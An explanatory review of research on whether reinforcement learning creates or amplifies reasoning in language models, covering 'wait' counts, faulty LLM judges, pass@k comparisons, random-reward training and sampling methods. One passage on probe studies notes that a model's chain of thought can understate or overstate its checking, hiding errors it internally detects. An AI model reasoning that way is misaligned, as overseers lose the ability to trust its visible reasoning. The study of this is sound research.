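| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word became about a hundred times more common during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. According to Kou and colleagues, the developers had included reasoning traces in that stage to prepare for later reinforcement learning. The timing of the increase identifies the stage but not the particular documents responsible. Other base models trained on data that included reasoning traces, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, also write the word often, as do all four of the Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested. Fewer new base models now lack reflection, so it is getting harder to test whether reinforcement learning can create it.

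Reinforcement learning then made the word more common in two runs. In the institute's zero-RL run, it rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at about 12. In MiMo's zero-RL run, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. But the word became slightly less common when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with GRPO and no drift penalty. At the same point in the institute's run, it had become 58% more common. A version with a small drift penalty gave no clear result. The word's frequency therefore depends on other details of the training recipe as well as accuracy rewards.

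Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it didn't write it once in about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word's decline could have been a side effect of the 3,072-token limit. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers reached that limit, so training favoured anything that shortened them, and a model that writes less may also drop habits such as using this word. The team repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished answers, and the word still fell to 0.0003 times its starting rate.

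This doesn't show that reinforcement learning removes useful reflection. In the planted examples, "Wait," opened sentences in solutions that were already correct, so the model had learned to write it without an error to respond to. The fine-tuned model also got stuck repeating itself in 15% to 20% of its answers. If "Wait," appeared more often in those failed answers than in successful ones, GRPO would make it less likely, as it would any token associated with failure.

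### A word is not a behaviour

Kou and colleagues measure use of the word "wait", and they acknowledge that a model can reflect without writing it. A model can also write "wait" without reflecting. They asked a panel of ten people with doctoral-level training to judge 27 uses from the end of main pretraining and 27 from mid-training. The panel found 2 reflective uses in the first set and 15 in the second, so nearly half of the uses were not reflective even after mid-training.

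The model also used "wait" differently as the institute's zero-RL run progressed. On one problem that it solved before, during and after training, it wrote the word 10, 16 and 36 times in solutions of roughly similar length. The base model used it to question results, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it before repeating something that was already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Doubled forms such as "Wait, wait" became more common too, but they already made up about 12% of the base model's uses. R1-Zero's famous passage opens with three of these words in a row, and a base model trained on similar text could plausibly produce that without learning anything new about reasoning.

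Longer keyword lists such as DeepSeek's match ordinary connecting words. Liu and colleagues avoided this by keeping only terms that strongly suggest reflection, such as "recheck" and "reconsider", and they left out "wait" and "try again" because both gave many false positives. Their list still produced some false positives. One answer said that if a value of k didn't work, the solver should increase k and "check again", which describes an ordinary search through candidates.

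A word list built from one model family's answers would also make other families look less reflective. Liu and colleagues found that "re-evaluate" was common in Qwen's answers and never appeared in those of the DeepSeek models, while Llama models often wrote "think again".

Sampling settings can also change the count. At a temperature of 1, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, which makes the model choose its most likely words more often, it wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its answers reached the length limit. Some of those answers were probably stuck in loops, though Kou and colleagues found the same increase during training when they counted only finished answers.

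Researchers often ask another language model to decide whether a passage contains reflection, hoping to avoid the problems with word lists. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this and found that it also made mistakes. In one answer, the model was looking for the greatest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500. It tried 496, found that 3 doesn't divide it, and moved on to 492, which is correct. GPT-4o-mini wrongly labeled this as reflection. Liu and colleagues then counted an answer only if both GPT-4o-mini and the word list flagged it, which removes many false positives but misses reflection that uses unexpected words.

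Kou and colleagues found a worse failure in a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. They took 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and from late in its zero-RL run, and the human panel labelled which ones were revisions. By the human labels, weighted to match the full set of answers, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in the run. The Qwen judge's labels on the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, closely matched the human labels.

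The faulty judge's agreement with the panel, corrected for chance, was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which many researchers would accept in a routine check. But its errors were concentrated in the base model's text, so they reversed the trend.

The panel's result suggests that real revision, as well as the word, became more common during OLMo-3's reinforcement learning. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only 60 sentences, but the whole plausible range for the later figure, 4.4% to 36.0%, is above the 1.3% estimated for the base model. Since the base model had already trained on reasoning traces, this supports the view that reinforcement learning amplified revision that was already present.

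### The claim from a trillion weights

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), mainly at Ant Group and Renmin University, make the boldest recent claim on the other side in *Ring-Zero*. They applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion weights, 63 billion of which are used for any one token. They report that self-verification, parallel reasoning and several other behaviours appeared spontaneously, with no examples written by people. A smaller model with 104 billion weights needed a hand-designed reward before it structured and verified its answers. They conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary.

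If this is right, Kou and colleagues' 18 runs may have been too small. But as Kou and colleagues point out, Tang and colleagues do not report how often the base model wrote reflective text. Without that figure, we can't tell whether training created the behaviour or made a rare one common. The comparison with the smaller model doesn't settle this, since a larger model could learn more habits from the same pretraining data and show more of them when reinforcement learning starts.

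Tang and colleagues' explanations fit the view that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors already in the base model better than the view that it creates them. They say that step-by-step reasoning has a very low probability in the base model, and they chose an update rule to amplify unlikely tokens. They attribute the model's use of phrases like "brain fart" and "nailed it" to forum discussions in its pretraining data. They also argue that pretraining sets a hard limit, because reinforcement learning can't supply a proof technique that the pretraining data lacked.

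People also shaped the training more than "spontaneously" suggests. Tang and colleagues raised the length limit in stages from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and they chose a form of the update that favours long answers. After the first stage, they selected the shortest correct solutions, had the model cut out redundant parts, and retrained the base model on what remained. None of these steps required the model to check its work, and some of the trimming removed repeated checks. But they affected which habits the model kept, so its final behaviour is not purely the result of the reward.

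In one of their examples, the model is asked for the joint moment-generating function of two random variables, a formula that summarizes their whole distribution. The model first confirms that the given probabilities add up to 1. After deriving a formula, it checks that the formula equals 1 when both arguments are zero, as any such function must. The final answer is correct.

The model never writes "wait" in the printed solution, but both checks would catch an error in the constant factor. The second is easy to pass, though, because the formula would still equal 1 at that point if the model had confused the two variables. Counting words like "wait" would miss this reflection, and a judge that counted it as a success would overlook how little the second check could catch.

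### Do the checks catch errors?

In the most direct test, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution to each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 7B | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

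The trained model uses the word much more often after errors and only slightly more often when there is no error. Kou and colleagues had predicted that heavy use would weaken the word's connection to errors, but their standard measure of how well the word separates the two cases rose from 0.77 to 1.29. A value of 0 would mean that the word appears equally often in both cases. The corresponding measure changed little for the sibling models that went through imitation and preference training before reinforcement learning.

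This is good evidence that outcome rewards can make a model more responsive to mistakes, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' multiplication results. But Kou and colleagues tested only planted arithmetic errors, and they measured whether the model reacted to an error, not whether it corrected it.

"Wait" is still a weak sign of an error. If one step in ten contains an error, the rates in the table imply that about 21% of the base model's uses of the word would follow an error, compared with about 24% of the trained model's. Roughly three out of four uses would therefore follow a correct step, even though the trained model is better at detecting errors. Some tools for estimating a model's uncertainty treat the word as an expression of doubt, but anyone who does this would need to calibrate it for each model.

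Kou and colleagues also inserted "Wait," into the model's text after a correct step, to find out whether the word itself causes revision. According to a model judge, the base model revised the step 6.7 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next," and the final model 15.3 points more often. But the judge had caught only about a quarter of the revisions that human readers found in a sample of such passages. An automatic check for changed numbers showed no effect, but it was unreliable too. The team calls the experiment inconclusive.

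#### Accuracy with and without reflection

Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's answers with and without reflection. They chose MATH questions on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts, then sampled 100 answers to each. They conclude that reflection doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because in nearly half of the cases the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

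Comparing answers to the same question keeps reflection from looking harmful just because it is more common on hard questions. But the comparison can still mislead if the model reflects mainly on attempts that are going badly. Suppose a model's smooth attempts succeed 90% of the time, and its flawed attempts always fail without reflection but succeed 30% of the time with it. If the model reflects only on the flawed attempts, its reflective answers will score 30% and its other answers 90%, even though reflection improved its results.

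Another problem is that if R1-Zero nearly always answers an easy question correctly, the two groups will score about the same, and the question will count as one where reflection didn't help. The result is good evidence against treating visible reflection as a mark of quality, but it only weakly supports the claim that reflection is useless. Liu and colleagues also say the test doesn't measure any benefit during training, when reflection may help the model explore.

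#### Suppressing the words

To see what the reflective words contribute, some researchers have stopped models from writing them. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), by Chenlong Wang and colleagues, set the probability of 17 such words to zero each time the model chose its next token. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, RL-trained models lost little accuracy as a result. In contrast, *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), by Chen Qian and colleagues, found that suppressing what it calls thinking tokens reduced accuracy.

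The studies conflict less than they seem to. A model that can't write "wait" may write "but" and carry out the same check, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that checking is useless. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers* (2026), Yahan Yu and colleagues describe such words as surface cues and say that suppressing them need not remove reflection. A large drop is also ambiguous, because banning common words can make a model produce text unlike anything it saw in training. To test whether checking matters, researchers would have to remove the checks and leave the rest of the solution unchanged, which is much harder than banning a list of words.

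#### Checks that confirm

*First Try Matters* (2025), by Liwei Kang and colleagues, finds that after a model reaches an answer, most of its reflection only confirms that answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, reports that many reasoning steps are decorative, meaning they contribute little to the result.

We would expect a fairly accurate model to confirm its answers often, even if its checks are useful. Suppose its first answer is right 80% of the time, and checking catches half of the wrong answers and fixes half of those it catches. Then 90% of checks will leave the answer unchanged, but accuracy will still rise from 80% to 85%. Whether that gain is worth the extra tokens depends on how long the checks are. If they double the length of every answer, two independent attempts would use the same number of tokens, and picking the better one might improve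 accuracy more.

GRPO also has trouble removing checks that only confirm a right answer, because it gives them as much credit as the calculation that produced the answer. Unless long answers hit the length limit, nothing discourages a model from checking far more often than it needs to.

#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations to estimate which answer the model favours before it writes one. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues found that the points in the text where the model reconsiders or changes course tend to occur where the probe's estimate shifts. So at least some visible changes of mind accompany changes in the model's internal state.

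However, probes don't show whether the internal change causes the model to write "wait" or whether writing the word changes how the model processes the problem in later tokens. Other probe studies have found that activations contain information about errors that the written reasoning never mentions. A model may therefore detect a mistake and continue without mentioning it, and its chain of thought can both understate and overstate how much checking it does.

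## New ability or better use of what the base model could already do

A trained model can score higher than its base model on the first attempt for two reasons. It may solve problems that the base model could never solve, or it may reliably solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Researchers can't distinguish these with one attempt per problem, so they give both models hundreds of attempts at each problem and compare the results.

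### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that k attempts include a right answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
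| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1% |

If training doubles pass@1 but the base model's pass@256 is as high as the trained model's, the base model could already correctly answer about as many problems, and training only made those answers more frequent, as the amplification account predicts. If the trained model keeps its lead at large k, it solves problems that the base model fails even with hundreds of attempts, which favours the creation account. But as the last row shows, a problem that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts looks almost the same as one it can't solve at all.

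The trained model can also score lower than the base model when both get many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Then average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

A high pass@256 is of little use without a way to pick out the right answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a base model 16 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It solved 36.7% of the problems at least once, but its most common answer was right on only 16.7%. For the version trained with GRPO, the figures were 40.0% and 26.7%. The two models could solve a similar number of problems, but the trained one was more useful to someone who didn't know the answers.

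### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. For mathematics, they compared trained models released by other groups with their base models. Most of the trained models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and started from Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights or from Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on the easier tests and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

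The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k grew the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested two models with unusually strong AIME scores, one of them the 7-billion-weight model that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO. At k = 1 these two were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models still overtook them at larger k. The same happened with programming and with questions about images.

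On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. For programming, Yue and colleagues list the results for a block of about 50 problems. The trained model solved 20 of them, and the base model solved 23, including 19 of those 20.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and measured it at intervals.

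| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model made most of its gains on new problems in the first 150 steps, and in that time it lost the ability to solve few problems. After that, its first-attempt score kept rising on the problems it was practising but hardly moved on new ones, and pass@256 fell on both. The model was probably over-specialising in a small set of questions, since it attempted each one about 230 times in 450 steps.

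Yue and colleagues say that base models consistently overtake the trained ones, which slightly overstates their results. On 500 MATH problems at k = 256, the versions of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained with six different algorithms reached between 96.4% and 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. The differences are tiny and the scores are close to the maximum, so these results show only that the base model doesn't always overtake the trained one.

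One control shows that pass@k can detect reasoning that training brings in from outside the base model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model, made by trace fine-tuning on R1's solutions, stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve.

Yue and colleagues offer a second, weaker kind of evidence. They measured the base model's perplexity on solutions the trained model had written to two AIME problems. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. It was low for these solutions, and they conclude that the base model was likely to produce them.

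A solution can have low perplexity under the base model even if the base model is very unlikely to write it, because perplexity is an average over all tokens and a few improbable ones barely change it. Consider a 2,000-token solution in which the base model gives 1,990 tokens a probability of 100% and each of the other 10 a probability of 1%. Its perplexity is 1.02, barely above the minimum of 1, yet the chance that the base model writes this exact solution is 1 in 10²⁰. The base model might write a different solution that works as well, but the perplexity of this one doesn't show whether it would.

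The base model also caught up in a test on newer models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and gave both versions 512 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. The trained model led by 8 to 10 percentage points up to k = 64 attempts, but at k = 256 it solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, the base model finished slightly ahead, at 68.3% against 66.8%.

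The measure has also become a routine way to test base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses it on hard problems because base models often break the required format and their results vary widely between samples. The report also finds that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raise a base model's MATH score. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no examples, so they may have underestimated what those models could do.

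### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With enough attempts, a model can also guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this is why base models appear to catch up with RL-trained models.

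Researchers proposed a stricter measure than pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-weight reasoning model to judge them. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a method derived from GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k as k increased, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after Qwen2.5's training data ended.

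The advantage was much less apparent on MATH and on AMC 2023, an easier contest, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had seen them, and that training only on mathematics with whole-number answers didn't prepare the model for Minerva's free-form physics.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that some correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems because the base model sometimes got them right without writing any reasoning, and the curves kept the same shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 such problems, and the trained model to 4 of 6. Their programming results are harder to attribute to luck, since a program that passes every test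 is very unlikely to be a guess.

Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few AIME problems, from much smaller models than those Wen and colleagues compared. Wen and colleagues' result depends on a judge whose mistakes could favour either the base model or the trained one. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer 100 times by unsound reasoning, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each solution. The chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%, which would help the base model. But the judge was trained on solutions from an R1 model, and if it rejects sound solutions written in another style, that would favour the trained model. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times per solution and found the same gap even when every run had to approve.

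They also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. The proof uses the same expression as the toy model of selection, (1 − q)·d, with q as the share of sound solutions, so the same limit applies when the model never samples a sound solution.

### Building tasks that the model has never seen

Researchers can't search the pretraining data of most base models, so they can't rule out that a model already knew how to solve a given competition problem. Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because researchers choose what the model practises. Several groups have used them to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills it already has separately.

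Lifan Yuan and colleagues' *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. According to *Composition-RL* (2026), their evidence comes from a controlled synthetic setting in which the training included composed problems.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports results in tension with this. Its problems are chains of small calculations over a finite field (a number system with finitely many numbers), where each calculation uses the result of the one before. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five parts. The model improved substantially on these if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. If fine-tuning had covered the same calculations only separately, the model did not improve, although it could do each one.

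The two results may differ because one model combined skills by chance more often than the other. The algorithm can reinforce a chain that a model completes only once in a hundred attempts, but not one that it never completes. A few two-part examples may be enough to get a model to complete a chain occasionally.

Training on single skills seems to be a poor substitute for training on combinations. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a different strategy from the ones in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that transfer works better in the other direction, since practice on composed tasks also improved the individual skills.

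*Composition-RL* joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first supplied a number in the second. The researchers tested models on chains of three problems. A 4-billion-weight model averaged 40.3% after ordinary training and 69.4% after training on pairs. A 14-billion-weight model averaged 70.1% and 80.4%, respectively. The models had not trained on chains of three, so they had learned something that carried over to longer problems.

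*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses the number puzzle from TinyZero to look more closely at what carries over to new problems. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After training, the model could handle puzzles with more numbers than it had practised with and solutions with tree shapes it hadn't seen. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some deep, lopsided ones.

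These experiments are the best support for the view that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it practised. They don't show that the base model's chance of success was zero, because the average score could also have risen from a very low success rate.

### Longer training and more computing power

Defenders of the creation account can also reply that the early experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier runs had used a single subject, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration could begin. Wen and colleagues also say the team detected new reasoning patterns but acknowledged a drop in pass@k. If that is right, the result is better evidence that the training produces new ways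 of reasoning than that it widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because pass@256 fell as training continued. But their run used only 2,000 questions and produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's run. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 slightly improved the trained model's results at large k, but it still fell behind the base model. They leave open whether a model trained in a much larger run could overtake the base model.

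Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), an Nvidia paper that reported statistically significant gains in pass@k at both small and large k, up to 1,024. The gains persisted on a set of recent programming problems, where guessing helps little.

More training won't help with problems that the model never solves. If a model solves a problem less than once in 256 attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will fail at least about 94% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this problem with a little outside help in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

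They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to sort them by difficulty. They then took ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these. After that, they applied GRPO to a suitable range of problems and repeated the cycle twice. Averaged over five starting models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

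So a model's limit at k = 256 isn't fixed, and about 60 worked solutions may have been enough to change it. But the stronger model supplied those solutions, so we can learn little from this result about what outcome rewards can do alone. The method also changed the choice of training problems, and this comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the solutions. Most of the five starting models had already had some training beyond pretraining, so "base" here means only the model before the experiment.

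The available runs suggest that further training on the same base model soon brings smaller gains. In Yue and colleagues' run, the first 150 steps added 15 points to the first-attempt score on new problems, and the next 300 added 3. On Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek's long run scored no better on AIME 2024 than *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which took about a tenth as many steps.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics prompts in at most 27 GPU-hours. They compare this with General-Reasoner, which started from the same base model and used 230,000 prompts and about 1,500 GPU-hours.

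| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Prompts | MATH | AIME 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 7.7% |
| Yin and colleagues, mathematics with a verifier | 5,000 | 79.8% | 14.3% |
| General-Reasoner | 230,000 | 77.0% | 16.1% |

The run with roughly 50 times as much computing power scored less than 2 points higher on the hardest test and no higher on the easier one. The two runs also used different prompts and checkers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks.

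These results do not justify conclusions about the largest models. A 4-billion-weight model may use up what its pretraining offers in a few dozen steps, whereas R1-Zero was still improving after 8,000 steps. Individual runs also vary too much for small differences to be meaningful. Wen and colleagues ran the public DAPO recipe on 32 AMD chips for over two weeks and reached about 44%, while the recipe's developers had reported more than 50%. It would be hard to tell a gap of that size from an effect of scale using a curve fitted to single runs.

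### Gains from rewards that carry little information

If most of the ability is already in the base model, a very poor reward signal might be enough to bring it out. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, tested this by training models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or wrong.

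*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which follows the same design, defines three such rewards:

- The random reward is 1 or 0 by the toss of a coin.
- The inverted reward is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones.
- The third is 1 when the answer matches a wrong answer that the model itself gives often.

Rewards assigned by coin toss are unrelated to the answers, so at the first update after sampling, the upward and downward pushes on any token's probability should cancel on average. Clipping can prevent them from cancelling when the algorithm uses the same answers for several updates. Suppose the clipping value ε is 0.2. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, so its increases never reach the limit of 1.2, but clipping stops its decreases at 72%. A token with a probability of 10% reaches a limit in both directions, at 12% and 8%. Random rewards could therefore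 make likely tokens even more likely.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this kind of explanation. It finds that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. Making the model give its most likely answer more often helps if that answer is right more often than a randomly sampled one. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers could improve a lot this way.

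Answer format probably also contributes to the gains. Liu and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depends heavily on the prompt template. With a bad template, any training that returns the model to its usual way of answering will raise its score a lot, whatever the training rewards. Even rewarding wrong answers might do this, since a wrong answer can have the right format and mostly sound steps.

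A third explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen some of the test problems and that training helped it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* takes this view, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better formatting or chance could produce the same change, so this rule partly assumes the leakage it is meant to prove. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training problems did not overlap with those used for Qwen2.5-Math, because none of its datasets is among the sources listed for that model. The model could still have seen the test problems.

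Training on a single problem also tests how little information reinforcement learning needs to improve a model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) introduced the idea, and *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended it beyond mathematics. The later paper reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. It also reports better results from training on a single problem than from training on larger datasets.

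One problem can't teach a model much chemistry, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. Many attempts at one problem can teach it a general habit, such as finishing its calculations or writing them out in full. The result is therefore good evidence that training amplified existing knowledge, but weaker evidence about whether the habit was new.

Yin and colleagues found a related effect with a different weak signal. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on ordinary chat requests and scored its responses with a model that predicts human preferences and never sees a reference answer. The trained model reached 79.2% on MATH, compared with 79.8% after training on mathematics problems with a verifier, and both methods raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, by about the same amount. Training with the verifier did better on AIME (14.3% against 11.7%) and on MBPP, another programming test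 (61.1% against 56.4%). Yin and colleagues point out that a good preference model may recognise correct reasoning, so this signal probably carries much more information than random rewards.

### Better sampling from an untrained model

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers likelier, a better way of sampling from the base model should work equally well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α, such as 4, and sampling answers in proportion to the result. This favours answers that were already likely under the base model.

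Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from the usual method, a low sampling temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model gives one answer starting with A a probability of 44%, and two answers starting with B 28% each. Squaring the first-token probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives B a 62% chance, because 0.56² is larger than 0.44². Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole answers gives A a 55% chance, because 0.44² is larger than 0.28² + 0.28². This second method takes account of how probability is split among the answers that follow each first token.

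There are too many possible answers to compute these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. After the model writes a block of text, the algorithm picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The algorithm then compares how likely the old and new versions are and usually keeps the likelier one. It repeats this several times before moving on to the next block.

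Karan and Du report that this sampler, without training or a verifier, nearly matched GRPO on MATH and beat it on HumanEval. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Its answers were also more varied than those of the trained models, so it did much better when allowed many attempts per problem.

With 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, the settings that Zhang and colleagues took from Karan and Du, the method has the model write roughly 43 tokens for every one it keeps. A GRPO-trained model needs extra compute once, for training, and then gets its score in a single pass.

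Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results on other models. On MATH, the sampler improved Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. Across two Qwen3 models and one Llama model, the sampler recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of answers that stopped without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Part of that failure is due to the sampler, which had more trouble with long answers, but it is still evidence against the idea that sharpening explains the whole gain.

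#### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then looked for where in an answer training makes the difference. They had the base model write each answer, but inserted the trained model's preferred next token whenever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of the tokens. On the 120 AIME problems, the base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

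The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which roughly 250 were borrowed, though the paper's subtitle refers to these as "a few decisions". Of the borrowed tokens that changed the text of successful answers, three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

But making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2% with no other help. The word may lead the base model to continue in the style of the longer reasoning in its pretraining data.

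When Zhang and colleagues instead used a fixed rule to add "Wait" after certain headings, the score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. So the benefit depends on writing the word in the right place. This fits the planted-error results of Kou and colleagues, whose trained model wrote "wait" more often after both errors and correct steps, but with a much larger increase after errors.

At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. However, the margin of error for its lead over the base model just included zero. If that lead is real, the trained model's choices were useful even on problems it failed, and its narrower range of answers had hidden this. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created new solutions, since the combined system is neither of the two models.

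### What depends on the Qwen2.5 models

The random-reward results rest on the narrowest range of models, because the accounts of Shao and colleagues' finding centre on Qwen2.5-Math. Yue and colleagues also relied mainly on Qwen2.5, but they found the same central pattern with Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhang and colleagues found it again with Qwen3. Two of Karan and Du's three models were from the Qwen2.5 family, and their sampler was much less effective on Qwen3 and Llama. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained results came from Qwen3 and Llama.

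Qwen2.5 became the standard starting point for small-scale research, but Alibaba hasn't published its full training data. Wen and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can tell whether Qwen2.5-32B solves an easy test problem by reasoning or by remembering it. An effect that appears only in Qwen2.5 models may come from their pretraining data or an unsuitable prompt template, and may not generalize to reinforcement learning on other models.

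### What each design can distinguish

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k on final answers | Problems the base model solves within k attempts from those it doesn't | Whether a missing solution is rare or impossible, and whether a right answer was luck |
| pass@k with checked reasoning | Sound solutions from lucky ones | Errors by the judge |
| Random or inverted rewards | Gains that need a verifier from gains that don't | Whether the rest comes from formatting, memory or concentrated choices |
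| One training problem | Knowledge gained in training from knowledge in the base model | Whether a general habit was new |
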